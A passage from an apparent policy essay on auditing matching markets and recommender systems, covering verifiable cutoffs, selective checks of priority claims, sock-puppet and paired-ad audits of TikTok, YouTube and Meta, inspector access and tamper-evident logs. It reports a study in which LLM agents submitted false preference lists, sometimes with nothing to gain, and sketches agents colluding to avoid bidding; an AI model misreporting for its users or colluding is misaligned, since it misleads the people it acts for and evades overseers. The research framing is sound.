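Lotteries weaken the protection further. Many schools put applicants into broad groups, such as siblings of current pupils, and draw lots within each group. A student may know her lottery number but not the others', so she cannot tell whether the child who got the last place drew a better number. Deferred acceptance is then not credible, even if all results are public. In Washington, D.C., school officials let seven politically connected families bypass the lottery in 2015. After this became public, a new chancellor bypassed the process for his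 daughter in 2017. Sirguiado and Xie recommend disclosing enough about the draw for students to verify their assignments.

The economists Hakimov and Raghavan, whose work Möller summarises, propose a procedure in which each participant names one option at a time, while the operator publishes provisional cutoffs and tells each participant privately where she stands. They show that deferred acceptance and top trading cycles can both be made transparent this way, although in general neither the cutoffs nor the private feedback is enough alone. The operator then has to account for each step as well as the final result. The drawback is that the procedure is slower and families have to respond several times instead of submitting one list.

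### How much information a full check takes

An authority might hope to prove that it followed the rule by publishing a short certificate. In *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski and Thomas (2024) study how short it could be by counting the bits, or yes-or-no answers, that must appear on an imagined public noticeboard.

In a city with 100,000 applicants and 100 schools, the authority can announce the result of deferred acceptance by publishing one cutoff per school. Each applicant who knows her priorities can then find her place by picking her favourite among the schools whose cutoff she meets. Each cutoff identifies one applicant out of 100,000, which takes about 17 bits, so all 100 take about 1,700 bits. Top trading cycles requires a cutoff for each pair of schools, or on the order of 10,000 numbers.

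Verifying the result is more demanding, because the noticeboard must contain enough information for at least one applicant to tell if the matching is wrong. Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that this takes at least on the order of one bit per applicant under both rules, or roughly 100,000 bits in this city. They also show that about this much information is enough, apart from factors that grow much more slowly than the number of applicants.

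These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. 100,000 bits is a small file, so the certificate's length matters more for privacy than for storage. Because the certificate grows with the number of applicants, a single page of cutoffs is not enough in a large market, and a public certificate may reveal something about the people it covers. Cryptographic methods could let an operator prove that it followed a rule without publishing the data.

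### False claims by applicants

An operator can follow its rule and still produce a wrong result if applicants lie. Schools often give priority to children who live nearby or have a sibling at the school, and some parents give false addresses. Checking every claim is expensive. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) shows which claims can be left unchecked under deferred acceptance without any risk to the result.

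They prove that a claim can affect a school's choice only if it could move the applicant above the admission cutoff, given some possible outcome of the other unchecked claims. Suppose a school has two places and ranks three students in the order 1, 2, 3 before considering any claims. Student 1 claims a priority, student 3 claims a higher priority, and student 2 claims nothing. Student 1 gets a place whether or not her claim is true, so nobody needs to check it. Student 3 gets in only if her claim is true, so the school must check hers.

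Running the procedure first and then checking only the students who won places would require fewer checks, but it can fail because a false claim can change the result even if the student who made it gets nothing. Suppose the hospital now ranks Emil first, Dina second and Farah last, and Farah wants no other job. If Farah is honest, the hospital rejects her, and Dina and Emil both get their first choices. If she falsely claims a priority that places her between Emil and Dina, she displaces Dina at the hospital, Dina displaces Emil at the museum, and Emil displaces Farah at the hospital. Farah gets no job, so nobody checks her claim, but it has caused Dina and Emil to lose their first choices.

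Bansal and colleagues' method checks only the relevant claims at each step instead. In their main simulation, it needed about one check per student, 76.3 per cent fewer than checking every claim would take. They used artificial markets and assumed that a check always reveals the truth. A real hiring platform that gives priority to certain qualifications would find some of them hard to verify, however much it spent. Still, the result is a reason for an inspector to concentrate on claims near the cutoff, including those of applicants who were turned down.

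### Language models as applicants

Personal agents may soon submit these preference lists for people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares what happens when language models take part in formal matching procedures with what happens when they negotiate freely.

Each market had five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. The researchers gave every agent a preference list and told it everyone else's. In the formal markets, the proposing agents each submitted a ranking, and one of five procedures then determined the matches. In the free markets, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject at any time. The researchers used two models, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They described the market as one for jobs, high school places or nursery places, used five sets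 of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of runs in every combination. When the researchers paired the negotiating agents at random in each round, no combination exceeded 60 per cent. When the proposing agents could choose whom to approach, most combinations fell below 70 per cent, but three reached 99 or 100 per cent. Free negotiation can therefore work very well, but only under some sets of preferences, and participants would not know in advance whether theirs was one of them.

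Deferred acceptance always gives a stable result for the lists it receives, so its failures came from agents that submitted false lists. For the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with people, the agents told the truth 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, while about 55 per cent of human participants did so in an earlier experiment. With both models, agents often misreported under immediate acceptance, and those that did frequently got a better match.

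The models also misreported when they had nothing to gain. Under top trading cycles, where a false list never helps, Gemini's rate of honest reports was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the researchers called the market a job market than when they called it a school or nursery market, although the preferences were the same. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may make fewer such mistakes. But sensitivity to wording is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent, because a proof that a rule discourages lying assumes that participants respond to the rule and not to its description.

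None of the checks described so far would catch an agent that submits the wrong list. The operator can follow its rule, publish true cutoffs and still give the user a job she did not want. To catch the error, she would have to see the list her agent sent.

### Systems that announce no rule

All of these results compare what happened with what the announced rule would have produced. A job board that ranks vacancies with a learned model usually announces no rule precise enough for anyone to show that it was broken. A nurse who finds a suitable vacancy in fortieth place cannot show that it should have been third, because she does not know its ranking score, nobody promised her a particular order, and the board may retrain the model next week. Two personal agents that negotiate a sale announce no rule either. Hoshino and colleagues could count the unstable matches in their free markets only because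 they had written everyone's preferences themselves.

An operator could still announce a partial rule, a promise about one feature of the result. Regulators have demanded something like this before, when the Civil Aeronautics Board made airlines disclose how their reservation systems sorted flights. The DSA's requirement to state the "main parameters" of a recommender system is less useful to participants, because any order a user sees will be consistent with a list like "relevance, popularity and your activity".

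Möller's distinction between stability and efficiency suggests that a better standard for an operator's promise is whether a participant could ever see something that proves it false. Only some of the promises operators could make would meet this standard.

| Promise | Who could expose a breach |
|---|---|
| Every open vacancy that meets a user's filters appears somewhere in the results | An employer who searches for its own vacancy |
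| With personalisation off, everyone who runs the same search at the same moment sees the same order | Two users who compare screens |
| No courier gets a delivery while a closer one is free | Two couriers who compare locations |
| Payments never affect the order of unlabelled results | Nobody without access to the scores |

The first promise would have helped the clinic whose vacancy dropped out at the candidate search. The courier promise resembles stability. If the operator also published how far away the chosen courier was, a closer courier could tell without help that the promise had been broken, just as the person who scored 90 could with a true cutoff.

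An operator can make such promises and still use a learned model. A job board could enforce most of them after scoring, along with its other constraints. The usual objection is that published rules invite manipulation. That concern is fair for the weights in a ranking score but much weaker for a promise to include every vacancy that meets the filters, although fraudulent advertisers would try to meet those filters too.

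A more serious problem is that operators would prefer to make promises that don't restrict them. A dating service could promise to rank members strictly by score, and keep that promise, even if a fifth of the score was based on fees. A regulator would therefore have to decide which promises to require. The promise about payments matters most for preventing steering, but it is the one participants cannot check.

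Negotiating agents could also use a formal procedure when places are scarce. For example, a registry of the kind Forethought describes could announce that it will allocate places on a course by deferred acceptance. It could not use this procedure for introductions between strangers, because they could not have ranked each other.

It is hard to get 100 applicants to pool their letters and preference lists, but their personal agents might be able to do it in seconds if the applicants agreed. This check would be independent only if different companies ran the agents. In the network that Zuckerberg has described to investors, Meta would run both the agents and the matching system they were checking.

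## What can be learned by testing from outside?

Academics, journalists and campaigners can test a job board without the operator's permission or access to its code. For example, a researcher could open two accounts that differ only in the sex of the job seeker, run the same searches on both and compare the vacancies shown. This is a behavioural audit, in which someone outside the operator feeds the system controlled inputs and analyses the results. Besides paired profiles, auditors use automated accounts, data from volunteers and advertisements that they buy themselves.

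### Paired profiles

If the two job seekers' lists differ by more than chance would explain, the stated sex changed what the board showed. The test establishes this only for those two profiles on those days, and does not measure how many real nurses are affected. Researchers can also use paired profiles to test CV-scoring software.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In December 2025 they set up pairs of TikTok accounts, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair shared a sex, a German location and an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The accounts searched for their topic for a day and liked what they found. Each pair then scrolled in parallel for an hour a day over ten days, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers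 dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that their software could not classify reliably.

TikTok showed the six remaining accounts 7,095 videos. A vision-language model classified 1,346 of them as advertising, and people who checked a sample agreed with the model on the type of video about 90 per cent of the time. Some were formal ads, which advertisers pay TikTok to show. The rest were promotional videos by brands and influencers, for which TikTok receives no fee. Most of these promotional videos carried no label.

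| Videos shown | Three minors | Three adults |
|---|---|---|
| Formal ads | 28 | 515 |
| Formal ads that matched the account's interest | 4 (14%) | 109 (21%) |
| Promotional videos | 237 | 566 |
| Promotional videos that matched the account's interest | 217 (92%) | 450 (80%) |

Some matches would occur anyway, because beauty products are widely advertised. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of ads on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 92 per cent of the promotional videos were about beauty, compared with 6 per cent for the other two minors, a difference of 86 percentage points. For adults' formal ads, the differences were only 10 to 16 points.

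The DSA counts content as advertising only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not cover the promotional videos. The researchers conclude that TikTok formally complies while most of the advertising that minors see escapes the rule. They support the claim about most advertising well, but their finding of formal compliance rests on 28 ads. Of these, 21 went to one account, which received more formal ads than the matching adult account. Three of the seven formal ads shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming.

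The 92 per cent figure could also have an innocent explanation. An account that likes beauty videos will get more beauty videos, and many of those are promotional. The test shows that personalised commercial content reaches minors, but not that TikTok selected the videos because they were commercial.

### Automated accounts and noise

The TikTok profiles were sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Auditors can also use sock puppets to study how behaviour affects the feed, for example by having one account watch cooking videos to the end while another skips them. Because the auditor controls an account's whole history, she can trace a change in the feed to something the account did, but she cannot show that real people behave that way.

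TikTok shows different videos even to accounts that behave identically. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran two US accounts at the same time, with identical instructions to watch every video in full. The hashtags of their videos overlapped by 10 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent in an earlier study. If an auditor gave one account a man's name and the other a woman's, and found a 10 per cent overlap, they could mistake the ordinary variation between identical accounts for different treatment of the sexes.

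For this reason, auditors have to repeat identical inputs. The differences among identical accounts measure the noise, and auditors can attribute an effect to a trait only if accounts with different traits differ by more than that. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, did this with accounts that moved through YouTube within seconds of each other, so newly uploaded videos could not explain any differences. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) went further and cloned its TikTok accounts from a single initial run, so the copies had the same history before the researchers changed a setting on one of them.

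An auditor's inputs may also fail to reach the system. After its TikTok test, *Revisiting* requested the accounts' data under the GDPR. The viewing history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. An auditor who reported that liking a video has little effect might therefore have been testing an action that TikTok never recorded. TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the test and 15 more afterwards, possibly because some of the proxy servers were not in their stated countries. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided the proxy problem by running its accounts on machines in the country, and used each account only once so that nothing carried over between tests. A system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

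### How many observations are enough?

Suppose a job board shows an advertisement to 12 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. An auditor wants to detect this gap with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. In other words, she wants to find a real gap of this size four times out of five, and to raise a false alarm only one time in 20 when there is no gap. The standard formula for the number of observations she needs in each group is:

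n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap, so small gaps take many observations to detect. Telling 11 per cent from 10 per cent would take nearly 15,000 observations per group.

The formula assumes independent observations, but 3,800 page views from one account are not independent. After a click on a kitchen job on the first day, the board may show the account kitchen jobs all week, so every later page partly repeats the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per account and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same account.

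*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to have political leanings and collected about 60 recommended videos from each, or about 1,500 in total, to check whether the training had worked. If ρ were 0.1, a value used here only for illustration, those videos would contain as much information as about 217 independent observations (1,500 / 6.9). At the same correlation, the job board test would need about 440 accounts per group with 60 page views each. Longer runs would barely help, because when ρ is 0.1 an account can't provide more information than ten independent observations, however many pages it views.

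The TikTok test of minors used one account for each combination of age and interest, and its significance tests treated every ad as independent. Its result for promotional videos holds despite this, since all six accounts showed gaps of at least 60 points, but its result for formal ads does not, because three pairs of accounts are too few to separate the effect of age from differences between individual accounts.

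A small sample can also make an operator look guilty. *Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, had sketched a similar test and suggested concluding that a platform profiles minors if they do not see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. Under that rule, a test too small to detect any difference would lead to the conclusion that every platform profiles minors. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference matters and check that the sample is large enough to detect it.

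### Settings that change the conclusion

Auditors also have to decide what their accounts do before and during the test. Chandio and colleagues trained YouTube accounts on 32 videos, either fringe or popular, then opened one more video and followed the recommendations ten steps deep. Changing the last video from fringe to popular raised the recommended videos' average view count by about 1.5 or 2.9 million beyond the noise, depending on the training. Changing all 32 training videos had a smaller effect, about 0.8 or 1.8 million views. Two teams could therefore train identical accounts, start from different videos and disagree about whether YouTube promotes fringe content. Earlier studies had contradicted each other on this question.

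Chandio and colleagues also found no significant difference between accounts that watched more of each training video and those that watched less, and they recommend shorter viewing to save money. But one of these comparisons had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the study could have missed a large effect. On TikTok, *Revisiting* found that watching a video for longer was the strongest signal.

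The length of a session also affects the results of a test. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) simulated a platform like Twitter and compared a feed ranked by predicted likes and reposts with a chronological one. When simulated users read ten posts per session, the typical post in the ranked feed was 11 times as old as in the chronological feed. When they read 50, it was four times as old. The ranking was the same in both cases, but readers who scroll further down a chronological feed reach older posts.

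The number of accounts a user follows had a similar effect. For users who followed between 10 and 100 others, the median age of posts was 4.8 hours in the ranked feed and 2.8 hours in the chronological one. With a realistic spread, in which many users follow hundreds of accounts, the median was 4.5 hours in the ranked feed and 47 minutes in the chronological one. An auditor whose sock puppets follow 50 accounts would greatly understate how much the ranking delays posts.

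Averages across users can also mislead. The simulated users, who were modelled on French Twitter accounts, mostly saw more of what they already agreed with when their feed was ranked rather than chronological. Users on the far left, for example, saw 42 per cent more posts by communist members of parliament and 31 per cent fewer by centrists. But across all users, the ranked feed showed posts by far-right members 70 per cent more often, and an auditor who saw only that average might conclude that the ranking favours the far right. The simulation does not reproduce Twitter's actual system, so these figures show how much an audit's results depend on its design, not how Twitter ranks posts.

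The choice of measure can change a finding even after the data have been collected. In *Revisiting*, a strict measure of shared hashtags made US feeds look roughly ten times as similar to each other as to most feeds from other countries. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, similarity was 80 to 90 per cent among US feeds and about 65 per cent across countries. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing both results can report either a large effect of location or a modest one.

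### Data from real users

Volunteers can supply the realistic behaviour that sock puppets lack. They install a browser extension that records what they see, as the German volunteers did for the study of ad explanations, or they request their own data under the GDPR and pass it on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built their simulation on data from such an extension, called Horus. Its 739 active users saw posts on Twitter 16.7 million times between October 2022 and January 2024. Their median session was 30 posts long, a figure that earlier auditors had to guess.

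Donated data can show what a group of real people saw, including ads and posts that no researcher would have thought to look for. They are much weaker evidence of why people saw it. If a volunteer's feed is full of conspiracy videos, the system may have pushed them or she may have searched for them. Sock puppet studies found that watching such videos on YouTube leads it to recommend more of them, while studies of real browsing records found that recommendations were not the main reason people reached extreme content. These findings are compatible, because real users ignore many of the recommendations that a sock puppet follows.

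Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. People who let researchers record their browsing may be unusually interested in politics or privacy. A browser extension also misses what they do in a phone app. Researchers who need the data later cannot always recover them from the platform. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the posts shown to sock puppet accounts on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces returned months later. By then, some posts had disappeared because of deletion, moderation or changes to an account's visibility.

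### Advertisements bought as a test

An auditor can also test a platform as a customer, by placing an ad with a neutral target audience and reading the platform's report on who saw it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues first developed the paired version of this test, in which two ads run at the same time with the same target audience. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the advertiser's targeting cannot be the reason, so the platform's delivery system must have responded to the ads themselves. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an early test on Facebook in which over 80 per cent of the people who saw a bodybuilding ad were men.

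The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook from outside by advertising real vacancies without asking it to favour either sex. Men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75 per cent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 per cent of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77 per cent for psychologists.

In June 2022, Meta settled a US case over housing ads. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The system adjusts bids while an ad is running so that the mix of sexes and estimated races in the ad's audience is closer to that of the people eligible to see it. When the parties agreed on targets, the Justice Department said court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

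The targets use a measure called variance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of an ad's views and its share of the eligible audience. If 40 per cent of the views go to men and 60 per cent to women, and the eligible audience is evenly split, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

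Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found a way to switch the system on and off from outside. They ran ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses twice each, once with a housing label, which activates the system, and once without it. They ran 36 pairs for a day each, with a budget of $20 per ad. They chose recipients from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex. Meta does not report the race of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers inferred it from their location.

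Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent without the system in 15 of 18 pairs. The reduction in variance by race is probably real but hard to measure, because outsiders cannot see the eligible shares. The researchers estimated those shares by averaging the audiences of the ads that the system had adjusted, so the same ads will tend to lie close to the estimate.

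But with the system on, ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 per cent more. The researchers looked at each group separately in six pairs with the hair ad. In four of those pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, so the audience became more balanced without either group gaining access. The settlement allows this because it measures balance by views, not people. As Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

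Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The researchers tested this with the hair ad. Without a label, its audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black. With the housing label, that share fell to 43 to 44 per cent, but with a job or credit label it was still 55 to 60 per cent. The test covered only one ad with three repetitions, but it suggests that the system does much less where no settlement requires it.

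### Disparities without a cause

Buying ads can show that an audience is skewed more clearly than it can show why. On Meta's platforms, ads compete in an auction in which each ad's value is its bid times the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. Ignoring quality, suppose the bid for an ad for mechanics is 100 cents and Meta predicts that 5 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women will respond. The ad is then worth 5 cents for everyone. If rival ads are worth 6 cents for women and 4 cents for men, only men will see it.

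Now suppose rival ads are worth 4 cents for everyone, but Meta predicts that only 3 per cent of women will respond. The ad is then worth 3 cents for women, and again only men see it. The auditor gets the same report in both cases. In the first case, women are more expensive to reach. The economists Lambrecht and Tucker gave this explanation for why gender-neutral ads for science and technology jobs went mostly to men. In the second, the cause is a prediction, which may repeat an old stereotype. The two cases need different remedies, but even the advertiser cannot see the bids or predictions that would show which remedy applies.

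Payments and objectives are even harder to detect. On the dating service described earlier, a tester could measure the effect of a fee that anyone can pay by creating two identical profiles, buying promotion for one and seeing how far it rises. The test would not reveal a private agreement between the service and a large client, or why the service gave fees a weight of 0.2.

A court or regulator may not need to know what caused a disparity before acting. Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* on a decision about Facebook's job ads by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, dated 18 February 2025. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests had established a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta then had to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and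 the US broadcaster KVIA reported that Meta failed to do so.

Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's rights watchdog also found indirect discrimination, in a ruling of 10 October 2025 that Meta rejected. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* notes that the watchdog recommended that Meta make changes within three months. Anyone with a small advertising budget can place the same job ads again and see whether the audience has changed, though only Meta can see whether prices or predictions had kept the ads from women.

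## What must inspectors see inside the system?

Someone who could read Meta's bids and predictions could find out why an ad for mechanics reached so few women. An inspection is an examination with this kind of internal access, including access to the operator's records, code, objectives, experiments, contracts and staff.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Auditors with black-box access can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them examine a model's inner workings, such as its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as documentation, data and internal evaluation findings. Auditors should state which access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results otherwise.

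*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. It adds that, resources aside, stronger access brings auditors closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even the ability to rebuild a matching system may not be enough, because an auditor with a perfect copy of the dating service's ranking would still not know why someone gave fees a weight of 0.2.

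### A ladder of access

| What the inspector can see or do | Question it can settle | In the dating example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Do different people get different results? | Profiles that pay appear higher |
| Match records, including rejected candidates | Whom did the system consider, and how did it score them? | Y beat X by 0.74 to 0.64 |
| Reruns with one input changed | Did this factor decide the result? | Without the fee, X comes first |
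| Objectives, weights and internal experiments | What did the operator want, and what did it know? | Staff tried several weights for the fee |
| Contracts, payments and staff | Who paid for what, and who agreed to it? | A client bought a favour that the formula does not show |

Even a careful inspector can reach the wrong conclusion without records of the rejected candidates. Suppose a freelance platform introduces 50 men and 50 women to clients in a month. The introductions look balanced, but if 100 men and 300 women qualified, the platform introduced half of the qualified men and one in six of the qualified women. The records also have to cover the candidate search, where the clinic's vacancy dropped out.

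A rerun tests a cause directly, but the inspector needs the model and the candidate data as they stood at the time. She may still underestimate an influence that built up over months. If an employer paid to promote a vacancy in the spring, the clicks from that promotion may still raise the vacancy's predicted popularity in the autumn. A rerun that only sets the autumn payment to zero leaves those clicks in the data.

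Inspectors can learn what the operator knew from its internal experiments. Platforms often test a change on some users before extending it to everyone. If the dating service's own test found that a higher weight for fees brought in more revenue and led to fewer conversations, the managers who approved the higher weight knew it would make the service worse for members. Records of such tests might have settled Delta's complaint about elapsed travel time.

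Some payments affect the score without being recorded as payments. For example, a sales team may promise a large client a minimum number of introductions, and an engineer may keep the promise by raising the client's "quality" value. The match records would then show a high quality value and no fee. An inspector could discover the arrangement by comparing the records with contracts and invoices, or by asking the engineer what the quality field contains.

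An inspector with access to the system's documents and code still needs its outputs, because the operator wrote the documents and may hand over code that differs from the code on its servers. Inspectors can use outside tests to check whether the system they are inspecting behaves like the one people use.

### A match record for one introduction

Suppose a museum wants a catalogue translated from Danish into English, and an introduction service proposes a freelancer called Noor. The service ranks freelancers by 0.5 × fit + 0.3 × chance of agreement + 0.2 × commission. A language model judges fit by comparing the museum's brief with each profile. The commission is the share of the freelancer's pay that goes to the service, scaled so that 20 per cent counts as 1. A full match record might look like this:

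| Field | Entry | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 7,318,204; 12 November 2026, 10:42 | Gaps in the numbering |
| Request | 40 pages, Danish to English, by 15 January, at most €2,400 | Whether the match answers the request |
| Inputs and their sources | Brief from the museum; languages from profiles; availability inferred from calendars | Errors, and guesses that the service treated as facts |
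| Candidates at each stage | 4,200 registered translators; 38 after the filter; 36 after constraints; 1 introduction | Who dropped out, and where |
| Scores | Noor: fit 0.80, agreement 0.70, commission 0.90, total 0.790. Petra: 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, total 0.765. Then the other 36 | What put Noor first |
| Rule | Version 14.2, with its filter and weights | Whether the service followed its own rule |
| Language model | Exact version, prompts, settings and full replies | Whether the judgement of fit holds up when repeated |
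| Constraints and overrides | One expired identity document; one freelancer on the museum's block list; no manual changes | Favours and exceptions |
| Payments | Commission of 18 per cent from Noor, 8 per cent from Petra; nothing from the museum | Who profits from the choice |
| Explanation shown | "Noor has translated for three museums" | Whether the stated reason mattered |
| Outcome | The museum hired Noor on 14 November; review due in January | Whether the match worked |

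Petra fits the job better than Noor and is just as likely to agree. Without the commission, Petra would score 0.685 and Noor 0.610, so the system introduced Noor because of the commission. The museum could not have learned this from the explanation, and Petra does not know that there was a job.

Storing such records is cheap for a service of this kind. An identifier and a few numbers take perhaps 30 bytes per candidate, or about 1 kilobyte for all 38. The text adds a few kilobytes if the record refers to stored profiles instead of copying them. At 5 kilobytes per record and a million introductions a day, a year's records fill about 1.8 terabytes. Keeping them costs less than $40 a month at an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

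Records for a large social media feed are more expensive to store. A billion page loads a day, with 500 candidates each, produce about 15 terabytes of records a day. Storing a year's worth would cost about $110,000 a month at the same price. The operator could instead keep full records for a random 1 per cent of page loads and short ones for the rest. That is enough to measure disparities between groups, but for most users who complain, no full record of their case would exist.

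How long to keep records depends on how long it takes to discover a bad match. The nurse in the earlier example quit after three months, so a job board that deleted its records after 30 days would have nothing to examine. But keeping records for longer builds up a history of every job a person has looked for, which gives people an interest in deletion, including the 37 freelancers whom the museum never met. One compromise is to keep full records for as long as participants can complain, then remove the identities and keep only what statistics require.

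### When a language model made the judgement

A weighted sum gives the same answer every time, but a language model may score Noor's fit at 0.80 on one run and 0.75 on the next. Her lead over Petra is only 0.025, and fit has a weight of 0.5, so a drop of 0.05 in her fit would erase it. An inspector who reruns the judgement once and sees Petra come first has learned little. The inspector would need to repeat it many times, with and without the commission, and count how often each of them wins.

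Inspectors need the exact model version, the instructions, the profiles as the model received them, the results of any searches it ran and the settings that control randomness. The log should also contain the model's full reply. If the model wrote "0.80, provided she is free in January" and the service stored only the number, the inspector would miss the condition. Many services rent their models from another company, which may withdraw a version before anyone complains. These services need a contract that keeps old versions available for inspections.

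The log should include the model's stated reason, but inspectors should treat it as a claim to test, since such explanations often omit what influenced the model. For example, an inspector could delete the three museums from Noor's profile and see whether her fit falls. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026) tries to make a recommender's choices depend on the evidence given for them. The recommender supports its choices with "preference proofs", which are arguments about what a user likes, drawn from evidence such as reviews.

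### Surveillance and collusion

A complete set of match records also shows what people want and what they would accept. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a dilemma for networks of agents that make introductions. Companies and states can use data on people's wishes for surveillance, harassment or exploitation if the data are too widely available, but criminals and others can use the network to collude if the data are completely private.

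Suppose an employee tells her agent that she would leave her job for the right offer. In an open registry, her employer could find this out by searching. Now suppose the agents of two building firms discover that neither firm wants to bid against the other. If nobody else can read the registry, a competition authority sees two ordinary bids and has no reason to look further.

Forethought suggests that a filter could control who sees which data, but it is unsure how best to solve the problem. It expects companies to build such networks anyway and, by default, to be too careless about privacy and surveillance.

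Overseers can avoid part of the dilemma because they usually need the answer to a question, not all the data behind it. The competition authority needs to know whether the registry introduced two bidders for the same contract to each other, but not who is thinking of leaving a job. Arrangements that release particular answers and withhold the rest are called structured transparency. Someone still has to choose the questions, and overseers will miss any form of collusion that nobody thought to ask about.

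### Secure rooms and AI auditors

The simplest such arrangement is a secure data room. The operator copies its records to computers it does not control and replaces names with codes. Inspectors run their analyses there but cannot take the records away. A reviewer checks each result before it leaves the room and might block any figure that covers fewer than ten people. The room logs every query so others can later see what the inspectors looked for.

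Results that are harmless separately can reveal information about a person when combined. An inspector could ask for the total earnings of 50 translators in a city, and then for the total of the 49 who do not speak Faroese. Both figures pass the ten-person rule, but the difference between them is one translator's earnings. The room can limit overlapping queries or add small random errors to the results, but either measure makes rare abuses harder to find.

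An AI auditor could read far more records than people can. In Forethought's sketch, two organisations jointly appoint one and agree on the questions. The auditor reads the confidential data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions and its assessment of whether it had good access or anyone tried to mislead it. The report leaves out the confidential data, which the auditor's servers then delete. For public institutions, Forethought imagines AI systems that continuously compare internal records with public statements and pass the most important discrepancies to people. A regulator could use the same method to compare a job board's explanations with its match records.

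Forethought thinks the basic comparison can already be done with decent reliability, but that it is much harder when an institution manipulates the data it hands over. False alarms would also be a burden. Suppose an auditor reads a million match records, of which 100 involve a breach. If it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other records, it produces about 1,090 flags, of which only about 8 per cent are real breaches. People would have to check the underlying records before accusing anyone, so some of the data would have to leave the sealed system.

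### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

Inspectors also need to know that the operator did not rewrite the rule or the records before the inspection. Cryptography can help, starting with the hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

An operator can use a hash to commit to a rule without publishing it:

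1. It writes down the rule, adds a long random string and computes the hash.
2. It publishes the hash before it applies the rule.
3. It later gives the rule and the random string to an inspector.
4. The inspector recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, outsiders who knew everything about the rule except the fee's weight in hundredths could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

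A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to records. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old record without detection would require changing every later hash. The operator could still recompute them all in secret, so it must publish the latest hash regularly. Everyone must also see the same hash, just as applicants must see the same cutoff. To allow deletion, the public log can contain only hashes of records combined with random strings. After the operator deletes a record and its random string, the hash remains, but nobody can practically use it to recover or guess the contents.

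A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets Noor confirm that her record is in the log without downloading everyone else's. The operator hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. If there are four records and Noor's is the third, she needs the hash of the fourth record and the joint hash of the first two. She can compute the root from these and her own record, then compare it with the published one.

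Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, so a million records need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Noor needs about 20 hashes, one for each level. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, less than a short email. Doubling the number of records adds only one more hash.

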